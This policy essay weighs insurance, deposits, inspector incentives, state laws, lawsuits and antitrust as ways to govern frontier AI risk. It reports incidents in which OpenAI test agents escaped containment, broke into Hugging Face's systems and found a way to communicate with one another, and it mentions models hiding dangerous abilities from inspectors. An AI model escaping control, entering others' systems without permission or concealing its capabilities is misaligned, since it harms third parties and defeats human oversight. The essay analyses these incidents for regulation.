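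In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (December 2025), Cristian Trout examines which effect would be stronger. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He concludes that insurance is most useful against catastrophic accidents, because customers already punish companies for ordinary product failures.

Labs might be unable to pay for a disaster, which is the obvious reason to make them buy insurance. Trout was surprised to find that this was not the main problem, having earlier treated it as such. A company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. For the firm in the example, that would raise the money available to victims from $1 trillion to $1.02 trillion, against damage of $10 trillion. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

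The labs have become richer since Trout wrote that a sudden $20 billion bill might bankrupt several AI start-ups. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion. By September 2026, it had more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Trout sees more promise in correcting other mistakes. Labs underinvest in safety research partly because their rivals benefit from it too. Suppose a project costs $300 million and would save each of five labs $100 million in expected damage. No lab would fund it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would, because it would save $500 million in expected claims. The insurer would also care about the whole industry's reputation, which one lab's accident could ruin for the others. It might also correct the optimism of founders who have never seen a disaster.

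Trout therefore wants a law that makes a few major developers buy catastrophe cover and leads them to form one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its customers. Because each lab would help pay for the others' accidents, it would have a reason to watch the other labs. He would not let a lab satisfy the law with an insurer that it alone owned. An antimonopoly campaigner might object to the proposal because it relies on an insurance monopoly to discipline competition in AI.

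Premiums alone would give this insurer little power. If the chance of a full payout were 1 per cent a year, a fair annual premium for $20 billion of cover would be $200 million, about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, which would matter to a lab only if the law barred uninsured labs from operating.

An insurer would also pay the same $20 billion whether the damage came to $20 billion or $10 trillion, so it would have no financial reason to work harder to prevent the larger disaster. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but expects that preventing smaller catastrophes would also prevent some larger ones. That is plausible for loss of control, if the same weak safeguards could allow both a small escape and a large one. It does not apply to people who use AI to seize power, because they would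 be acting deliberately and would not file a claim.

Anthropic seems to agree about the limits of insurance. It warned in its filing that a catastrophic incident could do so much damage that no insurer would cover it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times Australia.

### A deposit large enough to stop a race

If companies cannot pay after a catastrophe, the government could collect the money beforehand. David Tan works out how much it would need to collect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His model has two rivals, either of which can deploy AGI first. The first to deploy wins the prize, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss.

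In an invented example, deploying a system costs $100 billion, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each rival $1 trillion. Each rival faces the same 20 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion whether it goes first or second, so that loss does not affect its choice. Going first is worthwhile if the prize exceeds $125 billion, because an 80 per cent chance of winning it is then worth more than the cost of deployment. This threshold would be the same if the disaster were ten times worse.

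Tan proposes that a company hand over a deposit before it deploys AGI. Only the company that deploys first risks its deposit, so the deposit, unlike a loss that all companies share, still counts when a company decides whether to go first.

| What decides when a rival deploys | Size of the prize at which it deploys |
|---|---|
| The race alone | $125 billion |
| Its own expected loss in a disaster | $375 billion |
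| Both rivals' expected losses | $625 billion |
| The race, with a $500 billion deposit | $250 billion |
| The race, with a $2 trillion deposit | $625 billion |
| The race, with 40 per cent of the prize going to the loser | $625 billion |

The deposit must be twice each rival's loss for the race to end at the point that best serves the two rivals' combined interests. Tan calls this impossible in practice, because for a global catastrophe the sum would exceed what any company or government has. He thinks deposits are most useful for survivable disasters, such as critical infrastructure failures, and notes that a smaller deposit still delays deployment somewhat.

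The required deposit may be smaller than Tan suggests. He describes a deposit that a company forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his equation, though, the company loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe, which has a one-in-five chance in this example. If the loss were certain, a $400 billion deposit would have the same effect as $2 trillion does in his equation. Even $400 billion is about three times the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September.

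A lab that expected to dominate the world might give up even that much. Tan therefore proposes to combine the deposit with an agreement to share the prize. If the loser were sure of 40 per cent of the prize in this example, both rivals would wait without a deposit. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce on a winner with overwhelming power, which is the case Tan models.

His two rivals can also represent countries, in which case their losses include those of many of the people at risk. If they are companies, a deposit of twice each one's loss ignores the losses of everyone else, and it would have to be much larger to account for them. In every version, somebody has to decide whether the system should receive a safety certificate.

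### Paying inspectors to find trouble

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments create a market for AI regulation. The government would set the results that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to check them. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete, and might invent better tests than a government agency could.

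In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a game-theory model to ask how a government should pay inspectors. An inspector can invest in thorough tests or use cursory ones. Companies see this choice before deciding how safely to work. Some always work safely and some never do, but many work safely only when the inspector is thorough.

The obvious scheme is a bounty for each unsafe company that an inspector catches. Bova and colleagues recommend what they call vigilant incentives instead. The government pays every inspector, and takes the money back from any that misses unsafe conduct. In one of their examples, thorough tests cost an inspector 1 unit of money more per company than cursory ones. They catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while cursory tests catch none. The government pays 1.2 units. An inspector's profit then depends on how companies behave:

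| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cursory | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cursory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only under thorough inspection | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row shows why bounties fail. Companies behave well when the inspector is thorough, so the inspector catches nobody and loses the cost of the tests. Inspectors then learn to stop investing in tests, and companies go back to cutting corners. Under vigilant incentives, by contrast, the thorough inspector earns 0.2 and the cursory one has to return its fee.

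The other two rows show why the scheme is imperfect. If every company were always safe, a cursory inspector would earn more than a thorough one, so inspectors could grow complacent after a few quiet years. If companies were reckless whatever the inspector did, even thorough inspectors would lose money. Bova and colleagues find that vigilant incentives greatly improve safety but do not make every inspector thorough.

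All of this depends on the government finding out what an inspector missed. With hiring software, it often could. Rejected applicants complain, researchers can rerun the software on test applications, and the inspector that passed it can lose its fee. But if an inspector passed a model that was hiding a dangerous ability, the government might learn of the mistake only from the disaster, when taking back the fee would be little use. The government would have to test inspectors in advance, perhaps by giving them models with planted flaws and seeing who noticed. That requires expertise inside the government, which Bova and colleagues also consider essential.

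Licensed garages in New York passed more cars at inspection when they had more rivals nearby. This suggests another danger, that an AI company able to choose its inspector will have the same reason as car owners to choose a lenient one. Vigilant incentives encourage inspectors to be strict, but only if the fee at stake is worth more to them than a frontier lab's business. Bova and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies, which failed to notice new risks before the 2007–08 financial crisis.

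### Three state laws

American states have started with simpler duties, through laws in New York and California (described in the trade publication The Paypers, November 2026) and Illinois (described by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Law | Main duties for large frontier developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
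| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |

Incident reports help most when a small failure comes before a large one, because other labs can then fix the same weakness and officials can see whether such failures are becoming more common. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. A 72-hour reporting deadline also does not help if the catastrophe is over sooner or if no one survives to act on the report.

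Illinois's law is the most promising of the three for catastrophic risk because audits could find a weakness before it causes an incident. But annual audits are slow compared with model releases. Anthropic alone released several major models in 2026, so an auditor might examine one model while customers were using its successor. The first audits are also more than a year away, and some people who fear loss of control expect the danger within a few years.

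The penalties are small too. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. The fine matters mainly because it is public proof that a company broke the law, and customers, investors and other courts can use that proof.

These three laws would do little to help the regulator's other staff oversee a small vendor of hiring software, because it is not a large frontier developer. An audit requirement could cover both kinds of company, but the auditors would need different tests for each. They would compare hiring software's decisions across groups of applicants, and they would try to make a frontier model deceive them or escape.

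### Consumer law after Hugging Face

Governments can act without new AI laws. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used this power against companies that failed to protect their customers' data. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation it had begun that summer. The subpoenas were each more than 50 pages long and covered records of safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The month before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

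Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that in late October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, the latest public step in its AI safety investigation. The FTC has not accused the companies of breaking the law.

California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that its testing is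 a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. No court has ruled on either claim.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem all the major labs have found. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

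States already use consumer law against more familiar harms. At least eight are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, which they say has hurt children and given people dangerous medical advice. Those cases have identifiable victims, and a court can order the company to compensate them or change the product. The regulator's staff can therefore use the same power to punish deceptive or unfair conduct whether they work on short-term or long-term risk, which isn't true of most of the other tools.

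The deception claim is probably easier to apply to frontier labs than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public about its tests with what its staff were doing, without deciding how likely AI is to kill everyone. But a company can avoid the claim by promising less. Laws like SB 53 make that harder by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, which prosecutors can later hold them to. Disclosure may do more good in these cases than it does with Anthropic's shareholders.

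The fines are unlikely to deter anyone. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 violations, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as a separate violation. The state has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it may be hard to show that a failed test produced any.

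An injunction, a court order to stop or change what a company is doing, could matter much more. A judge could forbid OpenAI from running dangerous tests without proper isolation and monitoring. Unlike damages, such an order can come before a catastrophe, and its force does not depend on whether OpenAI could afford to pay for the harm.

To win on the nuisance claim, California has to persuade the court that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value. The break-in gives it real evidence of harm. A judge could reasonably conclude that tests of hacking agents need stronger containment, since it costs little and the agents have already escaped. It would be much harder to decide that a lab should not train its next model at all, because the judge would face the same unreliable probabilities as the regulator. A coalition of advocacy groups is nevertheless asking a court to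 consider something close to that. Its lawsuit accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

An order against OpenAI would also bind only OpenAI. Better isolation for its tests would barely slow it down, but if a court ordered anything more burdensome, Anthropic and Google could continue at their current pace unless California sued them too.

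## Would changes to the AI market made now last?

Suing the labs one at a time would take years, and the most dangerous systems could arrive first. The claim that market governance can bridge the debate therefore assumes that a change made to the market now would last until those systems arrive. For that to happen, governments must still be able to change the market, they must act soon enough, and the market must then settle enough for the change to last.

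Those conditions are hard to combine, because if a regulator can easily reshape a market this year, a rival, an investor or an inventor can probably reshape it again next year.

### The market at the end of 2026

Competition among frontier labs looks healthy. Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council told an antitrust event in March that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now," according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He counted at least five frontier labs and called it a blessing that every week one overtakes another on some benchmark. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November. Anthropic charged 20 per cent less for its new model than for its predecessor, and Alibaba offered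 one for less than a fifth of Anthropic's price.

ITIF's *Antitrust and AI*, a summary of the Washington think tank's testimony to Congress in April 2025, makes the same case for chips and cloud computing. Nvidia overtook companies that had led the computer business in earlier periods, and new firms such as CoreWeave have entered cloud computing to profit from AI. The summary therefore considers antitrust action premature. *From open internet to open intelligence*, from the think tank Brookings, shows more concern about the layers beneath AI applications. It warns that AI will not spread widely if a handful of companies control the bottlenecks.

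These two readings mostly describe different layers of the AI market. A price war between labs doesn't weaken Nvidia's hold on AI chips. CoreWeave gives labs another cloud company to rent from, but it buys its chips from Nvidia too.

Starting another frontier lab is also expensive. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He says the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs now have essentially no access to the most advanced systems.

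Much of the labs' money has come from companies that own the layers below. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, has rights to its intellectual property until 2032 and takes a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google, has invested in Anthropic and also competes with it. A company with shares in two rivals loses less when one falls behind, so these holdings may slightly weaken the race. They also make the labs less independent than they would seem from a count of five.

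Some of these arrangements will last for years. Microsoft's rights run well past the date by which many people who fear losing control of AI expect that to happen, and Anthropic's very large computing commitments will probably tie it to its suppliers for a long time.

The market for applications is much easier to enter. Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models, grew from nothing to more than $100 million in annual revenue in 18 months. Reform would have the most scope to change this part of the market, but a small firm's success may not last either.

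### How quickly others catch up

The clearest evidence of how long a lead lasts comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

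Other researchers have found gaps of a similar size. The table adds results from Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*), the British government's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*), and the software nonprofit Mozilla (reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

| Who measured it | When | What they measured | How far open models trailed |
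|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The real gap may be wider. Raschka notes that labs may have stronger models that they keep private. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to the questions they can see.

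Mozilla also estimated that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. But Epoch AI's general measure of the gap grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, so the gap seems fairly steady.

Followers keep up partly by buying the same training material as the leaders, later and for less. Leading American labs pay enormous sums for new data and simulated tasks on which models can practise. Chinese labs often buy it afterwards at a steep discount, according to the newsletter Interconnects (see also *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026). Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation.

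Copying would quickly undo some reforms. Suppose a government merged five labs into three because it thought three cautious labs would be safer. Within months, other developers, some of them in other countries, would probably have models as good as those the three labs had at the time of the merger. A reform meant to increase the number of labs would survive copying more easily, because copying also adds capable labs.

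Copying a model does much less to loosen control of the chips and cloud computing it runs on. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who download it still have to rent computing power, often from a large cloud company.

Developers can also stop releasing their models openly. The Japanese news site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Meta has moved from open Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark, and that Moonshot has tightened its licence terms. Meta cannot take back the Llama models people already have, but those models become more outdated every month.

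### What would make a lead permanent

Internet search shows how a lead can last. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes a loop in which a search engine learns from what people type and click. Better results attract more users, who bring in more advertising money, which the company can spend on becoming the default search engine on more phones. In 2021 Google paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion for default placement. Its share of American searches rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020.

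AI companies may develop a similar loop. Interconnects suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' reactions. A developer that gives its model away sees little of what people do with it.

Customers' own data can also keep them from switching providers. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, compare a new AI model to a borrowed phone, powerful but of little use without your contacts and messages. An assistant that has learned someone's projects, writing style and family circumstances over a year is hard to replace, even with a better model.

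AI that speeds up AI research could have a far larger effect than either. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or, if AI systems start to improve AI, accelerate dramatically. If it accelerated, a lead of a few months would mean a larger gap in capability. By Mozilla's figures, a model 4.4 months behind the best closed models can handle tasks a little more than half as long as they can. If automated research made the leaders progress four times as fast, a model still 4.4 months behind could handle tasks only about one-ninth as long.

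Labs behind the leader would also speed up if they could copy or buy its research tools. If they could not, whichever lab was ahead when the acceleration began might keep its lead in the market. A reform would then have to take effect before the acceleration began, and nobody knows when that will be.

### Open protocols

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss want to settle the technical rules by which AI products exchange data early. They think software shapes a market sooner and more decisively than legislation, which often arrives after companies have locked in their customers. *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets*, on the website of O'Reilly and Strauss's AI Disclosures Project, contrasts a railway, whose owner decides who may use the track, with a road system that anyone can join.

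Their main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created and anyone may use for free. Suppose ten AI applications each need to work with 20 services, such as email, calendars and code libraries. Without a common standard, programmers have to build 200 connections. With one, each application and each service needs a single adapter, 30 in all. A small company can then offer an assistant that works with the same services as Google's. By August 2025 developers had built more than 5,000 MCP adapters for services, and OpenAI and Google had said they would support the protocol. MCP has since moved to a foundation outside Anthropic. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* calls this a partial guarantee of the protocol's independence.

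A shared standard for connecting to data is no use if the data's owner blocks access. Moure and colleagues report that Salesforce, which owns the messaging service Slack, restricted a rival's access to data while launching a competing product. OpenAI did not let other developers read what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even when the user agreed. Moure and colleagues would therefore require the largest platforms and AI companies to let users take their data and their assistant's memory elsewhere. They would also let authorised assistants act on other platforms, such as by sending an email. A European law already requires banks to give licensed companies access to customers' accounts if the customers consent.

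Protocols are among the most durable of the proposed changes. People still use the basic rules of the internet decades after engineers wrote them, long after many of the first internet companies disappeared. But Moure and colleagues concede that a lasting protocol doesn't guarantee lasting competition. Email and the web run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate email and web browsers. While promoting an open standard, Anthropic temporarily cut off a coding company's direct access to its models when OpenAI was about to buy that company.

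Portable memory would make switching easier, which in Gan's model reduces the reward for arriving first and so slows the race. It would also help ordinary users. Giving an agent permission to act is riskier, because one that can send messages and change files on many platforms can do more damage if it misbehaves. Moure and colleagues propose narrow permissions that expire, which would matter to both groups of the regulator's staff.

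### A five-year lawsuit

The US case against Google's search monopoly gives some idea of how long a large antitrust remedy takes. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in October 2020 (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*). Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024 (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). A year later he ordered Google to share some search data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. His final judgment lasts six years, and most of its terms were due to take effect after 180 days (PPC Land, *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*).

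The table compares these dates with the 18-month scenario behind Gan's model, in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists.

| Stage of the Google case | Months since the lawsuit began | How many times the 18-month scenario would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling that Google broke the law, August 2024 | 46 | 2.6 |
| Decision on remedies, September 2025 | 59 | 3.3 |
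| Final judgment, December 2025 | 62 | 3.4 |
| Most terms due to take effect, June 2026 | 68 | 3.8 |
| Appeal hearing still not scheduled, October 2026 | 72 | 4.0 |

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the ruling during the appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that the appeals court usually takes about a year to decide. The government and the states filed their own appeal in February. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) describes it as a response to the modest limits Mehta had imposed. If the adviser persuaded the government to bring a similar case against an AI company this month, and it moved as fast as the Google case, the final judgment would come in February 2032.

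A slow antitrust case can still affect AI, even if the market changes before the case ends. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta writes that generative AI became a serious threat to search engines between his ruling and the hearings on remedies. It had begun to weaken a monopoly that had seemed secure for more than a decade. Mehta extended the remedy to AI products so that Google could not carry its dominance in search into the new market.

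But the help may not go to the companies an antimonopoly campaigner has in mind. Mehta names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble keeping their right to the shared data, so a remedy for Google's old monopoly could strengthen one of its largest rivals in AI. The government fears that the remedy is too weak, and argues in its brief that a "competitive window may close" while Google keeps spending its monopoly profits.

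The 18-month figure comes from a scenario, and progress could be much slower. Counting from today would also give the lawsuit more time, since AI may take years to reach the scenario's starting point. But a government that waited until then to sue would almost certainly be too late.

### Faster tools

Merger review is quicker because a government can stop a deal before it happens. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in September 2020, a month before the government sued Google. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase, arguing that Nvidia could cut competitors off from Arm's designs, and Nvidia dropped the deal about two months later, in February 2022.

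But merger review can only prevent a change in the market. It can't break up a company that grew large on its own. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre 2024), which mapped 25 leading companies and about 80 large mergers and acquisitions, found that companies came to dominate their layers of the AI industry mostly through this kind of growth. It also found that labs and cloud companies had mainly formed partnerships rather than merged, and partnerships are harder for merger authorities to challenge than acquisitions.

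A government can change its own purchases even faster. In its next contract, a ministry could require audited hiring software or an AI assistant whose memory it can move to another supplier. Vendors that depend on the ministry would have to comply at once. The effect on the rest of the market would depend on how much the government buys and whether vendors find it easier to make one product for all customers.

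Conditions on chips and cloud services could reach furthest. Aguirre notes that computing power is easier to measure and restrict than data or algorithms. A government could require a cloud company to check a customer's safety tests before renting out enough chips for a very large training run. Because so few companies supply those chips, officials would need to supervise only a handful of firms, though a successful break-up would weaken this tool.

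Governments can also threaten such measures quickly. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might stop American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models.

Conditions on access to computing power would become less effective as chips and training methods improved. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best systems' performance within a year. A condition on cloud access might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about a year. That delay would be useful if safety researchers needed the time, but officials would have to renew it with each generation of models.

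### Too early or too late

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. People know too little about a young technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, city planners in 1910 could have designed streets around something other than the car, but they could not foresee traffic jams and suburbs. Planners today know about both, but they would have to rebuild the city to design it differently.

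Economists disagree about whether more competition between frontier labs would raise or lower the danger, so the regulator could easily choose the wrong market structure. If the adviser is right that changes made now will last, the regulator's mistake will last too. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. By that standard, portable data, purchasing rules and time-limited conditions are better than a forced break-up, which a government could hardly reverse. But measures that are easy to reverse may not last beyond the government that introduces them.

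How much the premise is worth depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive.

If the long-term risks are two years away, a new antitrust case would come too late to address them. Regulators would have to rely on contracts, merger review and conditions on computing power, and the effects of these measures would not need to last long.

If they are 20 years away, an antitrust case could finish well before then, but the new market structure would have to last through many new inventions. Google's dominance of search lasted longer than most, and it still faced a serious threat from a technology that hardly anyone used when the antitrust case against Google began. There would also be time to study how competition affects safety before choosing.

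The premise that changes made now would last is most plausible if the danger arrives in perhaps six to ten years. A case brought now could be over by then, and a remedy as long as Google's could still be in force. Even then, reform would be most likely to last among chip and cloud companies, where change is slow, but governments would find it hardest to start there. Reform would be easier to start among the labs, but a competitor a few months behind could soon undo it.

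## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver for slowing AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the US government to let frontier labs slow down together. This would change the market without a break-up or a five-year lawsuit. The argument that followed tested in practice whether market governance can bridge the debate over AI risk, because people who fear catastrophe and people who fear corporate power had to respond to the same proposal.

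### A request to slow down together

Amodei made the request in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, his two main reasons for acting now were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents, Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, if labs used the time to improve alignment.

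The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on development.
3. Governments extend the coordination to countries such as China, with international inspections.

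The second step raised the antitrust question. In Holland & Knight's example of how it might work, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, labs would not develop it further until it had passed agreed alignment tests. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, on the kinds of training run, and on the use of AI to improve AI.

He described the permission he wanted in two ways. A footnote mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" for coordination that would help with pacing. He also wrote of a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express reported. These requests are very different, because two labs that discuss how agents escaped from a test are exchanging information, while two labs that promise not to train a larger model this year are agreeing to compete less. Some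 of the replies dealt only with exchanging information.

The other lab heads mostly backed the slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, but said the next day that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, linked the essay to his own plan for an industry standards body, which would write tests and work with federal agencies and national laboratories. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it.

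Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the proposal. According to the French technology site Clubic, he argued that labs already have a strong reason to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That may be true of a chatbot that gives bad advice, but after a catastrophe it would be too late for customers to switch to another product.

### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

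Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Judges assess most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal per se, which means judges condemn them without considering any benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and restricting output in this category.

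Two bakeries that each bake 1,000 loaves a day can raise the price of bread by agreeing to bake only 700 each, even if they never discuss prices. A lab's output is harder to count, but an agreement to slow down would leave customers with fewer or weaker models. If the labs had jointly postponed the flagship models they released in November, customers would have waited longer for them and for Anthropic's price cut, and that loss would have been the same whether the labs acted out of fear or greed.

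A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), which Holland & Knight cites, an engineering association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low-priced engineering work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because antitrust law assumes that competition is good for the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. A lab that says racing makes AI unsafe is making much the same argument.

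The labs would have a better chance under antitrust law if the delay were a by-product of a legitimate joint project. The ancillary restraints doctrine allows competitors to accept a restriction that is secondary to such a project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose three labs develop a two-month test for models that hide their abilities. A promise not to release a model before the test ends would delay the release, but the test would be pointless without that promise.

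David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the labs had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown when they could have stressed joint safety protocols. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia would apply the doctrine strictly. They argue in a comment that a restriction does not qualify just because it accompanies a lawful project, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. An agreement to stop training until safety research catches up would be hard to justify under that standard, because the delay is its main purpose.

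The European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions more than the law required. The carmakers had been working together on technology to reduce emissions, but then agreed to fit smaller tanks for exhaust-cleaning fluid. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI labs could face a similar accusation if they agreed not to adopt safety measures.

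The same danger exists for agreements meant to improve safety. Suppose several labs agree to test every new model for 30 days. If a lab that used to test for 60 days may keep doing so, the agreement can only make models safer. If that lab has to stop at 30, the agreement resembles the one between the carmakers.

American law already protects some cooperation on safety:

| Protection | What it covers | Where it stops |
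|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, experiments, prototype tests and exchange of research information. Judges must apply the rule of reason, and a losing company can limit what it pays to the actual damage. | It excludes agreements that restrict output. |
| 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information | Technical details such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it | It does not cover the exchange of prices, output, costs or business plans, and it only describes how federal agencies enforce the law. |
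| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | A full antitrust exemption for sharing threat indicators and defensive measures | Congress wrote it for cyber threats, and it may not cover other AI safety research. |

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could probably have told its competitors how its agents had found a way to communicate and how to stop others from doing the same. But none of these protections clearly allows OpenAI and Anthropic to agree not to train larger models before 2028.

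### Felstead's safe harbour and the reply that existing law is enough

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, had argued for more protection before Amodei's essay. His *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists what labs could usefully do together, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, and sharing computing power for safety work. They could also agree to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold, an idea he takes from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*. Under that scheme, a lab whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would tell its competitors, and all of them would stop similar work until they had dealt with the risk.

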